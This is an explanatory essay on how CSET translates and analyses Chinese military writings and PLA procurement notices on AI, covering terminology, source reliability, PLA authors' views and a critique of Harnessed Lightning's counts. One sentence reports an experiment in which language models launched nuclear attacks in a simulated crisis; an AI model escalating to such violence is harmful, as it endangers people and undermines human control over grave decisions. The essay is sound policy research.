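# How CSET translates and uses Chinese military writings and purchasing records on AI

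## What Chinese military sources does CSET use, and how do they reach English?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. It opened in January 2019 and studies how new technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing and biotechnology, affect security. It also studies how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and serves as China's military, is adopting AI. For example, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examines nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the PLA and state-owned defence firms awarded in 2020.

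CSET uses open Chinese sources, including the PLA's daily newspaper, its academies' journals, and the notices its units post when they want to buy something. Little of this appears in English, so CSET publishes full translations of some documents. Its analysts also read Chinese sources themselves and translate individual sentences or findings for their reports. Without a full translation, readers of a report can't see what surrounds a striking sentence and have to trust that the analyst picked it fairly.

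Ben Murphy manages CSET's in-house translation team and co-wrote *Harnessed Lightning* with two others. He previously spent fourteen years at the Central Intelligence Agency, where his jobs included linguist, analyst, editor and translation manager. Murphy also keeps the public *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) supports. It gives each Chinese term a preferred English rendering, any alternatives, a note and the date of the last change. The glossary helps where word-by-word translation would confuse readers. For example, Chinese writers call the Soviet Osa air-defence missile the "gecko", after its NATO codename, and a literal translation would produce a name that no English reader could look up. Where a company has no English name, Murphy marks his own version as tentative.

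### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA writers describe three phases of military modernization. Mechanization (机械化) gave the PLA ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) links them through sensors, networks and data, so that units can share what they see. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI and autonomy to automate some operations and help commanders make decisions. The phases overlap, and PLA writers discuss pursuing all three together.

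Each phase has a matching idea of war, and Masafumi Iida traces the shift through official texts in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022). In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, scholars at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences named materials, energy and information as the three elements of warfare. Mechanized armies used materials and energy to win by destroying people and things. Informatized forces would also use information, and might paralyse an enemy's chain of command through cyberattack. The government's 2015 defence white paper made "informatized local wars" the basis for military preparation. The July 2019 white paper added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon".

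Kania (2020) quotes the same line from the 2019 paper as "Intelligent(ized) warfare", and the brackets show how hard the term is to translate. The word is ordinary in Chinese. 智能 means intelligent or smart, and 化 works like the English endings "-ize" and "-ization", so 智能化 is the process of making something intelligent, just as 机械化 is the process of making it mechanical. "Intelligentization" keeps the sense of a process and keeps the names of the three phases parallel. "Intelligent warfare", which Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) use in their study for the research organization CNA, sounds more natural but could also mean war fought cleverly.

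Other translations include "smart", used in the official English text of the 2015 white paper, and "intelligencization", "smartification", "cognification" and "AI-ification", used by various writers. Translations of the term for the second phase also vary. Kania (2025) writes "informationized" where CSET writes "informatized". The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a PLA newspaper article on artificial general intelligence available in English on the forum LessWrong, concedes that "intelligentized" is awkward but keeps it because Western scholars of the PLA have settled on it.

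The PLA had no official definition of "intelligentization" as late as September 2021, according to Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, so two authors who use the word may mean different things. The word is also common in civilian industry. In a plan from the city of Tianjin, CSET translates 智能化 as "intelligentized" in passages on monitoring marine engineering equipment and on loading ships with machine vision. Anyone who searches Chinese documents for 智能化 will therefore find a good deal of material on ordinary automation.

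### Who writes the sources, and with what authority

The Strategist's *China military watch*, a column from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, ranks Chinese writing on war by authority. The Party develops the theory of warfare. The Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the PLA, turns that theory into strategic principles and a military strategy. It then works with the Academy of Military Sciences on operational concepts and doctrine. The official military press contributes to that work from a lower level.

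White papers and official plans are the most authoritative statements of policy. The State Council Information Office publishes the defence white papers, and ministries, cities and the Central Military Commission's own departments publish plans. When a phrase such as "intelligentized warfare" appears in a white paper, the leadership has adopted it. But these texts give little detail and describe what officials want. CSET has called high-level strategic plans poor indicators of how AI is developing in practice, and has noted the common objection that public statements from Beijing are "cheap talk". It therefore also read sources lower in the hierarchy, written by PLA officers and people in the defence industry.

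The most accessible of these writings appear in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the armed forces, and on its website, China Military Online. The newspaper's readers are mainly serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, though the public has been able to buy it since 1987. Editors review its content for agreement with military and Party positions. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* ran on page 7, in the Military Forum section, on January 21, 2025. It was part of a column on intelligentized warfare that had passed 70 instalments by April 2023.

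PLA Daily articles go through editorial review, but that does not make them policy. Iida's footnotes cite two articles, published there within five months of each other, that disagree about intelligentized warfare. In March 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's Army Infantry College described it as the highest form of informatized warfare, a continuation of what the PLA was already doing. In July, Li Shijiang and two co-authors from the National Defense University called it another major military revolution, comparable to the arrival of gunpowder or the steam engine. The editors evidently found both views acceptable, and quoting either article alone would give a false impression of consensus. A PLA Daily article is good evidence of what an officer may argue in public, but showing that a view is shared requires many articles, or the same point appearing in a more senior document.

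The newspaper and website also carry news of exercises and units, but the coverage has gaps. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in May 2025* (2025), one of a monthly series, draws on China Military Online and the defence ministry's site and notes that the articles generally hide units' true designators. Political signals can be easier to pick up. The Jamestown Foundation looked back through PLA Daily after the purge that followed the fall of General He Weidong in October 2025 and judged that daily readers would have been less surprised than most. It also admitted that confirming evidence was easy to see everywhere once the purge had happened.

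Journal articles are longer and more technical. Kania counts the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among the PLA's authoritative institutions, while Bassler and Noon call the theorists' writings on intelligentization "not authoritative". These views conflict less than they seem to, because the Academy's researchers are worth reading for its role in writing doctrine, but a signed article is still one researcher's argument. A book that an institution publishes as its collective work, such as *The Science of Military Strategy*, is stronger evidence.

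Many of the journal authors are not soldiers. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* uses 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, written by PLA officers and researchers, defence industry engineers, and academics. An engineer whose employer sells warships has an incentive to argue that the navy needs more of them. The China Maritime Studies Institute (CMSI) at the US Naval War College cautioned readers of a translated article on future Chinese surface ships that it came from an industry journal and might reflect advocacy (CMSI, 2025). It is therefore worth checking who employs the author before relying on a claim about what the PLA needs.

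Reading many articles helps keep one unrepresentative author from skewing the findings, and other researchers do it too. At the RAND Corporation, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with senior officers' public statements. But even a large collection of articles still consists of opinions and plans. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that outsiders lack the systematic and reliable information needed to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

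Purchasing notices partly fill that gap. Procurement staff in PLA units and state-owned defence enterprises write them for suppliers, to get goods and services, so the "cheap talk" objection is weaker. The two main kinds are requests for proposal (RFPs), in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids, and contract award notices, which name the winner. An RFP is evidence of demand, and an award notice is evidence that somebody ordered something. Neither establishes that the product works or that a unit has it. A notice from one unit also reveals little about strategy, for which the white papers and journals are a better guide. CSET has used more purchasing records than a human translator could handle, and in its later studies it machine-translated the requests.

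### How CSET makes a published translation

CSET's translation of the 13th Five-Year Special Plan for science and technology military-civil fusion follows its usual procedure. Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of moving technology and other resources between the civilian and military sectors. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued the plan in 2017 jointly with the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission.

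The original was a Word file on the ministry's website. CSET links to a copy that the Internet Archive captured in May 2020, so the Chinese text remains available even if the ministry removes the file. An outside contractor, Etcetera Language Group, translated the document, and Murphy edited the translation. CSET added a short summary at the start, which gives the plan's period (2016 to 2020) and its purpose of breaking down the barriers between military and civilian research, and defines military-civil fusion. The full translation follows.

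CSET labels its additions "Translator's note". One explains what a Five-Year Plan is, and another directs the reader to an English version of a strategy that the plan cites. CSET also gives the Chinese characters after terms that readers might misunderstand. This matters most where two Chinese phrases have similar English equivalents. The plan uses 军民结合, which CSET translates as "military-civil integration", for the years before 2016, and 军民融合, "fusion", for the current policy. Without the characters, a reader might think the translator had just varied the wording.

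A full translation also preserves details that a summary would probably drop. The drafters began with successes, including the BeiDou navigation satellites and the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. They then complained at some length that the policy lacked top-level design, that departments did not coordinate, that the criteria for transferring results between the sectors were unclear and that the incentives were too weak. The full translation lets readers see both passages, even if an analyst quotes only the successes to show China's ambition or only the complaints to show its difficulties.

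The format has since become more exact. For a set of guidelines on AI industry standards, CSET (2025) lists the issuing agencies, the website, a live link and an archived link, the translator, the editor and three dates. The agencies dated the guidelines June 5, 2024, the government put them online on July 2, and the translation is dated October 1, 2025, fifteen months after that. This is a long time in AI, so anyone who cites a CSET translation should check the date of the Chinese text as well as the translation's.

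CSET translated only part of Tianjin's 2018 action plan for military-civil fusion in "intelligent technologies" in full. Murphy and Lorand Laskai, then a visiting researcher, translated the technical language word for word and summarized the rest. They state at the top that the document is in "CSET voice", meaning that the sentences are CSET's description of the plan, and that every footnote is CSET's own. A phrase such as "the plan then briefly discusses, in general terms" is therefore the translators' judgement and should not be quoted as the words of Tianjin's officials.

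The city wanted to work more closely with the Academy of Military Sciences on advanced AI, including "intelligent operating systems" and drones. It also wanted a platform through which local companies could bid for PLA research and production contracts. The plan listed processors with at least 256 cores, optical polishing machines to reduce the effect of foreign export controls, and brain-computer interfaces for wheelchairs, unmanned vehicles and automatic sniper rifles. These were a municipal government's aims for 2018 to 2020, and the plan is not evidence that they were achieved.

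The mixed format also has weaknesses, some of which a careful reader can catch. According to CSET's summary, the plan omits how Tianjin would fund its objectives. But a later paragraph in the same document covers finance, including central government subsidies, the Haihe Industry Fund and corporate bonds, so "vague" would have been fairer. In a list of six defence industries, CSET prints 航空, the ordinary word for aviation, after "aerospace". The slip is trivial, but a reader can find it only because CSET includes the Chinese.

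### Where to find PLA authors in English

Most of the documents in CSET's catalogue are civilian. They include Ministry of Science and Technology notices on AI pilot zones, schemes to recruit foreign scientists and national innovation plans. CSET has also translated a draft export control law, a government office's budget and a state think tank's article praising how the United States combines its military and civilian industries. The two fusion plans are closer to the PLA, as is a document on militarily useful technologies issued by SASTIND, the state agency that supervises the defence industry.

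A search of these listings found no stand-alone translation of a PLA Daily article or any other text by a PLA author. One may exist, since CSET's file numbers had passed 640 by October 2025. Currently, though, most PLA writing reaches CSET's readers as quotation and paraphrase inside reports. Readers of *China's Military AI Roadblocks* get the analyst's selection from 59 articles, and to see what else a given author wrote, they need to read the original in Chinese.

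Other institutions publish full translations of PLA texts. In January 2022, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* in its series "In Their Own Words". Analysts use the series. For example, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), which is testimony to a congressional commission, cites its translation of a Party communiqué.

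CMSI began its public series in April 2024 with two articles on AI and unmanned forces from People's Navy, the Chinese navy's official newspaper. In the first, Zhang Long sets out what military AI can and cannot do. In the second, Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin argue for the advantages of unmanned combat forces. CMSI (2024) names the professor who translated both articles and the colleague who checked the translations. Later issues draw on other kinds of publication. The article in CMSI's *Building a World Class Navy in a Comprehensive Way* (2024) comes from a history journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, and *The U.S. Marine Corps Concept for 'Stand-In Forces'* (Yue, Wang and Li, 2026) comes from an internal PLA journal that outsiders rarely see. The institute has also begun to release translations from the past thirteen years that it had shared only with a limited circle.

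The third publisher is the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, through its project Interpret: China. Its editors choose documents by the standing of the author and publisher, how often others cite them, and whether they give the official line or a new argument. CSIS warns that translation often requires subjective judgement. Researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology appear in the project's military section, but most of the pieces listed there are about Ukraine and the Starlink satellites. CMSI's first two translations are a better place to start for a complete article on AI by a PLA author.

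## What do PLA authors say about AI and war?

Most PLA authors who write about AI expect it to transform warfare, and many doubt that the PLA is ready. They have largely had to work out for themselves what an intelligentized war would look like. The PLA still had not released official guidance on the subject when Sam Bresnick wrote *China's Military AI Roadblocks* for CSET in 2024.

### What an intelligentized war would look like

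PLA Daily printed one of the fuller recent accounts on November 24, 2026. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding How Intelligentized Warfare Changes Cognition"), Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) start from the limits of the human brain. In earlier wars, they write, reports moved up the chain of command to one commander, whose judgement got worse when there was too much to take in. In an intelligentized war, software would correlate data from every domain within seconds and might infer an opposing commander's habits from a mass of communications. People would remain responsible for strategy, questions of value and invention. Zhang and Meng summarize this division of work as 人脑定性、机器定量, roughly "the brain judges, the machine calculates".

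Soldiers, drones and command posts would all share the resulting picture, so the rest could fight on if an attack knocked out a headquarters. Because the best plan keeps changing in a fast fight, commanders would stop searching for it. Software would list the options with their current odds and drawbacks, and the commander would pick one that was good enough.

The PLA aims to paralyze the enemy. In the online magazine War on the Rocks in June 2020, Michael Dahm described its ultimate goal as "cognitive advantage", the ability to adapt one's own system of forces faster than the adversary can. In an interview with the Lawfare podcast, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), Bresnick explained the related concept of systems destruction warfare, in which the PLA would attack the communications, logistics and command networks that hold an enemy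 force together, instead of destroying its ships and aircraft one by one. AI would help find the weak points.

PLA theorists disagree about whether AI will revolutionize war or just improve informatized war, and about how much a commander would actually see. Zhang and Meng promise a continuously updated "battlefield film". Other Chinese analysts expect AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it, according to the RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military Rules Before Algorithms") argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by themselves, because armies first had to change their organization, tactics and command.

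### Hopes, fears and the American lead

CSET's first study of this literature, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (CSET, 2020), covers 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence industry engineers and academics at leading universities wrote between 2016 and 2020. CSET assessed their arguments about military capability and strategic stability, which roughly means that neither of two rivals sees an advantage in striking first.

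The authors were hopeful about AI's military capabilities. They expected machine learning to improve detection, targeting and strikes, and to lower the cost of deploying forces or signalling with them. They had the most hope for intelligent munitions, drones, and software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Their main reservation was that AI would make weapons vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs an enemy designs to make a model err.

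They were more pessimistic about stability, most often arguing that AI could make miscalculation or escalation more likely and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They feared that American advances would overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or reduce the time China had to respond to an attack. They mainly had in mind the AGM-158C anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits flaws in networks, and software for decision support and training.

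CSET compared these fears with open reporting and found that the authors tended to overestimate the US military, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It likened the fears to Cold War worries about a "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The authors in Bresnick's later study, whose articles date from 2020 to 2022, had much the same hopes. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, had already called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a driver might on a bend. But most of the authors thought the United States was ahead, and some thought the gap was growing. Authors from a laboratory at Tsinghua University wrote, in CSET's translation, that "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy", presumably meaning intelligent weapons and systems rather than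 spying. Bresnick thought this might be an overstatement. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee, 2023) also reported that most Chinese analysts seemed to think the PLA was far from any revolutionary use of AI.

These writings are weak evidence of the actual gap between the PLA and the US military. If Chinese authors exaggerate what the US military can do, they will think the PLA is behind however capable it is.

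### The obstacles they name

The authors' accounts of their own side's problems are more useful. To find them, Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic papers, for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". The search returned about 250 papers. He read in full the 130 he judged relevant to military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding it. CSET groups the barriers under seven headings.

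| Obstacle | A complaint from the articles | A remedy that some authors propose |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Machine learning is hard to explain, so people may not trust its recommendations | Restrict where the military deploys AI |
| Data | Some military data exists only on paper, according to authors at the Dalian Naval Academy | Algorithms that learn from small samples; help from commercial data firms |
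| Network and cyber security | An enemy could contaminate training data until a system becomes unusable | "Zero-trust" networks; blockchain records |
| Sensors | Chinese firms make many kinds of sensor, but well below the best foreign quality | State funding for better sensors; larger numbers of ordinary ones |
| Communications | Jamming breaks the links between drones and their ground stations | 5G; networks that reorganize themselves; more autonomy |
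| Standards | Developers are building unmanned boats and submarines without robust standards | Common standards for algorithms, data and testing |
| Testing and evaluation | Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet | Standard test datasets; dedicated sites for unmanned equipment |

Some of these problems would trouble any military. Neural networks are hard to explain in any country, and a PLA author who says so may be repeating what engineers everywhere know. Bresnick identifies data, sensors, standards and testing as areas where China's difficulties may be specific to China.

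The data problem is the easiest to believe. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data of its own. Authors complain that exercises lack the scale and intensity of battle, so a model trained on exercise data may behave differently in combat. More fighting might not solve this, since some authors say confusion and enemy deception make battlefield data hard to label correctly. The services also do a poor job of sharing the data they have. In the interview, Bresnick gave the example of a unit with good drone imagery that never shares it with a unit that has none.

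The 2020 study named three main obstacles: access to data, a shortage of high-end chips, and personnel who lacked technical literacy or security clearances. Bresnick deliberately left out workforce problems, so their absence from his list does not mean the PLA had solved them.

Bresnick's sample is limited to 59 papers that he picked because they discussed barriers. The other 71 relevant papers, more than half of the total, were not about barriers. Only 20 of the 59 had authors from the PLA or its academies. Another 16 came from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities, while most of the rest gave no affiliation. Bresnick's phrase "Chinese defence experts" is therefore more accurate than "the PLA".

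Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so where an author only recommended that China develop something, Bresnick counted the recommendation as a sign that the PLA lacked it. That is reasonable in a censored system, but it means that some of the "admitted" weaknesses are his inferences from recommendations.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The authors in this sample have serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action. Some write that AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. Others warn that autonomous weapons are unreliable and hard to predict, that people may not be able to control AI completely, and that a malfunction could start or widen a war between great powers. They also mention civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces, and at least one calls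 for caution in applying military AI.

Most of these objections concern the current state of the technology, and better technology would resolve them. Bresnick found that these authors appeared to favour developing the next generation of systems despite the risks, because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning.

The sharpest practical disagreement among PLA authors is over what to do when the enemy jams a drone's radio link. A drone that needs an operator's approval is of little use once the connection is lost. Some authors would therefore give drones more autonomy, while others would spend the money on sturdier networks. Whichever view prevails will strongly influence how much autonomy unmanned weapons have.

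Officers in operational units can sound less hesitant. In PLA Daily in January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, described a new way of assigning strikes. Commanders would publish a live list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons, assign the tasks and end by "autonomously closing the kill chain", in the translation by Wang and colleagues. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Gao and Chen call this software a decision support system, a term that usually means a commander still decides, but it is hard to see where a commander would do so in their description.

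Some criticism of LAWS is also aimed at other countries. Pei, Shi and Huo of the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country", evidently the United States, to intervene in other regions. In the same article, they expect clusters of unmanned systems to become the "main actors" in warfare, and they don't seem to think China should abstain from using autonomous weapons.

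### What has changed since 2022

The RAND study covers January 2024 to July 2025. Besides PLA journals, it draws on general AI and defence industry journals in which PLA researchers often publish. For many articles, the team had only an abstract or summary.

Wang and colleagues found that PLA writing on kill chains had become detailed. Researchers write about recognizing radar jamming, tracking ships, guiding missiles in their final approach, and judging whether an approaching drone is a scout, an attacker or a decoy. They also publish many algorithms for flying drones in formation and dividing targets among them. PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains.

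Logistics is the other large theme. Units report using AI to run their warehouses, and one group of authors imagines humanoid robots that repair equipment at the front with portable 3D printers. The authors concede that power supply, motion control and unreliable algorithms are obstacles. The team found accounts from several regions of what units were doing in logistics, but it found only concepts for faster decisions and cooperating drones in PLA publications from those 19 months. However, Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers were testing swarms in which one operator controls more than 200 drones.

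Generative AI is the obvious new topic. Jingdong Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes it as a core support for producing information that commanders need and for following a changing battlefield. It has also led PLA authors to worry about hallucinations, fake signals and videos that might fool their own systems, and "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only what the algorithm has selected. They still complain that data is scarce and that commanders don't understand AI. Chips were one of the three main obstacles in 2020, but Wang and colleagues have no heading for them when they group the problems that PLA authors admit. American export controls may have made the subject too sensitive to discuss, though that is a guess.

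The findings differ most strikingly on risk. Most authors Bresnick cites thought that emerging technologies could harm strategic stability, whereas Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI. They suggest that PLA researchers may be uninterested, may discuss these topics only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians. Among civilians who do write about them, Haotian Qi (2021), at Peking University, warned that both the strengths and the weaknesses of AI could endanger stability between China and the United States.

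The difference between the two samples may alone explain much of the contrast. Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which was bound to return articles on those subjects. The RAND list includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an essay on nuclear escalation would be out of place. Nobody has yet run the same search on both periods, so it would be rash to conclude that PLA authors have stopped worrying.

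*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the January 2025 PLA Daily article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, is one counterexample. It appeared during the period RAND studied, in a newspaper that RAND's team searched. A translator outside CSET produced the English version with AI assistance. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

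Rong and Hu expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, to speed up science itself, not merely improve existing weapons. Better predictions might prevent some wars that begin in miscalculation, but they might also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence. Rong and Hu also expect AGI to spread more easily than nuclear weapons.

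They describe a dilemma over autonomous weapons. A state loses much of the weapons' deterrent effect if it refuses to let AGI fire them, but if it agrees, it hands life-and-death decisions to machines with no stake in them. They insist that AI must remain under human control but leave open whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves.

Some of Rong and Hu's sources appear to be second-hand. They credit Cornell University with an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in a simulated crisis. Researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions ran the experiment and posted their paper on a website run by Cornell. The press often makes the same mistake, so Rong and Hu probably read about the experiment in the news.

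### Is it cheap talk?

A lot of PLA writing is what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning a message that a liar can send as easily as an honest person. For example, *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* ("Intelligent Technology Helps Put Military Theory to Use") (Li Shuwu, November 2026) proposes a system of virtual wargames, a mechanism for keeping theory up to date and a framework for combining information. Its opening sections don't mention any specific unit, exercise or result.

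CSET replies that people who work on the technology reveal more than strategic plans do. This is a fairly strong answer to the charge of propaganda. The authors write for one another in specialist journals, and most of the articles in Bresnick's sample are hard to find on the open internet, so he got them through a service CSET subscribes to. Anyone who wanted to deceive the Pentagon would publish somewhere easier to find. Bresnick also thinks the journals may be less censored than the mass media, although PLA bodies, defence companies and other state entities run the journals that published over three-quarters of his 59 papers.

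The reply is weaker on what the authors know. Bresnick conceded that their influence was completely unclear, that they might not know of the latest breakthroughs, and that those who did know could hardly publish them. An engineer can therefore honestly report that a problem is unsolved when a classified laboratory has already solved it.

Admissions of weakness are not necessarily more trustworthy than boasts, because authors may be looking for money or promotion. People seldom volunteer facts that hurt them, but admitting a problem does not hurt an author who would receive the funds to fix it. The complaint about sensors in the table comes from the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who goes on to argue that the state should fund sensor companies. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a study of 140 Chinese articles, opens with a quotation from Wang Li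 of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a defence electronics company. He writes that "China urgently needs to catch up" and should vigorously develop military AI, and his employer would presumably do some of that work.

American contractors also say that the other side is winning, and they and their Chinese counterparts can't both be right. Bresnick did his study partly because people in US defence start-ups kept telling him that China would soon pull ahead unless the Pentagon spent more.

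A general statement that China lags is therefore weak evidence, much like Major General Zeng Haiqing's claim that intelligent combat systems will make "instant kills" possible. Specific complaints are better evidence, especially when they embarrass the author's own institution and it would not profit from the remedy. The naval academy authors who wrote that military data sits on paper, for example, had no obvious product to sell. Even specific complaints need some discounting, because the PLA has long tolerated certain kinds of self-criticism. It has a stock phrase, the "five incapables", for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises, so an author who blames poorly trained commanders takes little risk.

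Repetition makes a claim somewhat more credible, though authors do copy one another. CSET in 2020, Bresnick in 2024 and Wang and colleagues in 2026 all found authors complaining about scarce data, in articles that span almost a decade. This complaint also fits the easily checked fact that the PLA has not fought a war since 1979. The claims about standards and testing have no such outside support, and the best available check on them is whether the PLA later spends money on those problems.

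## How did "Harnessed Lightning" measure the PLA's purchases of AI?

*Harnessed Lightning*, which CSET published in October 2021, examined what the PLA was spending money on. Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence firms posted between March 30 and December 1, 2020. They picked out the contracts that seemed to involve AI and read them alongside PLA writings. The notices cover only eight months, in the first year of the pandemic. The study's counts are useful, but its headline estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI is much less reliable.

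### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

Nearly half of the notices are requirements, price inquiries, invitations to bid, or changes and cancellations, and the authors list another fifth as "other". Only 21,086 announce that somebody won a contract, and some of those are confidential or secret, so the authors could see little beyond a title. That left 18,354 public awards, for everything from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete CH-4 combat drones. (The authors' own table of notice types adds up to 18,573 public awards, but the difference is too small to matter.)

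Calling all of these PLA contracts is a stretch, because Chinese procurement records treat state-owned defence firms as extensions of the PLA, as CSET explains in the notes to its data release, *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. The PLA's five service branches made 3,726 of the 18,354 awards, and companies, academies and regional commands made the rest. The branches made a larger share of the AI awards, 188 out of 343, but the largest single buyer was China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets and satellites, with 82.

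To find the AI contracts, "Harnessed Lightning" searched contract titles for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm", "prediction" and "learning". It then excluded 180 of the 523 matches after a review of their titles and descriptions. The word for "learning", for example, had turned up military education as well as machine learning.

"Harnessed Lightning" defined AI broadly. It counted off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, but excluded drone moulds, wing parts and automatic drilling equipment. Its examples of electronic warfare purchases include a "smart pressurizer" and automatic protection switches for fibre-optic lines, which sound more like ordinary telecoms equipment than AI. It also concedes that nearly all the vehicle contracts use the word "intelligent" without making clear what the intelligence consists of.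 The 343 contracts are therefore for things that buyers called intelligent, automatic or unmanned, and an unknown, smaller number of them involved machine learning.

The search could also miss AI contracts, because its 14 terms don't include "recognition", "neural network" or "big data". It would have missed a target recognition system with a plain title, for example. To look for such cases, "Harnessed Lightning" used Elicit, a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3. Elicit reviewed 1,000 rows of the original data, using the 523 labelled contracts as examples but without the search terms. It flagged a few extra contracts, none of which turned out to involve AI. This is reassuring, but even if Elicit overlooked nothing in that sample, the search could still have missed several dozen AI contracts among the 18,354.

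CSET put the 343 notices online with machine translations, so readers can dispute whether a given contract belongs in the set. They can't redo the selection, because CSET didn't post the 180 rejected contracts or the thousands that never matched a search term. CSET also removed any text that would reveal where the notices came from, and the PLA had already blanked out some passages.

### What the contracts were for

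Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the 343 contracts by hand into seven applications. The 41 left over went under "other".

| Application | Contracts | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | Underwater vehicles for the Strategic Support Force, then the branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | A system for processing text in several languages |
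| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | "Intelligent" packaging for bullets |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | A drone for microwave reconnaissance and jamming |
| Simulation and training | 22 | A drone simulation and training centre |
| Command and control | 15 | A decision-making model for battalion and company commanders |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | Deep learning software to detect targets at sea |
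| Other | 41 | Accelerator cards for computers |

The authors used Elicit to check these labels too. It learned from their labels for some contracts and then labelled others. At first, its labels matched theirs in 50 percent of cases. One author reviewed the disagreements and changed some of the labels, which raised agreement to 62 percent. The authors settled the remaining disagreements using their own judgement.

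This comparison is a weak test. A program that labelled every contract "vehicles" would have agreed about 35 percent of the time, and part of the improvement came from changing the human labels after seeing Elicit's. "Harnessed Lightning" doesn't report whether two people labelled the contracts independently, which is the usual check. Vehicles lead by enough that they would probably still rank first with a different coder, but the order of the three smallest categories could easily change.

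"Harnessed Lightning" also mistakenly says in its conclusion that a plurality of the PLA's equipment contracts concerned information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. Its own count puts that category fourth, with 29 contracts, compared with 121 for vehicles.

A low count of public purchases may reflect secrecy rather than a lack of interest by the PLA. Fedasiuk wrote in a Politico article, *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, that China did not appear focused on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch, and that command systems and targeting software were the least common purchases. But a military would keep such purchases secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important command projects are probably classified. Base 311, the unit chiefly responsible for psychological operations and online propaganda, certainly exists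 but does not appear in any of the public notices.

"Harnessed Lightning" also concludes that the PLA wants AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare. This may well be right, but the contracts alone would not establish it. Only five were for autonomous underwater vehicles, though others covered seabed mapping and sonar. Much of the evidence comes from other sources, such as Chinese research papers and reports of sea trials.

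### Who sold the equipment

Of the 343 contracts, 331 named a supplier. There were 273 suppliers, and none won more than four contracts. Of these suppliers, 166 (61 percent) were private companies, most with fewer than 50 employees. Only 108 suppliers, about 40 percent, were private companies founded since 2010, so CSET overstates the result when it lists among its key findings that most suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

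Small private firms sold a surprising amount of AI equipment to the PLA, which is known for buying from large state-owned companies. However, public notices mostly cover small orders, which suit small firms, and the state-owned companies may dominate the secret orders.

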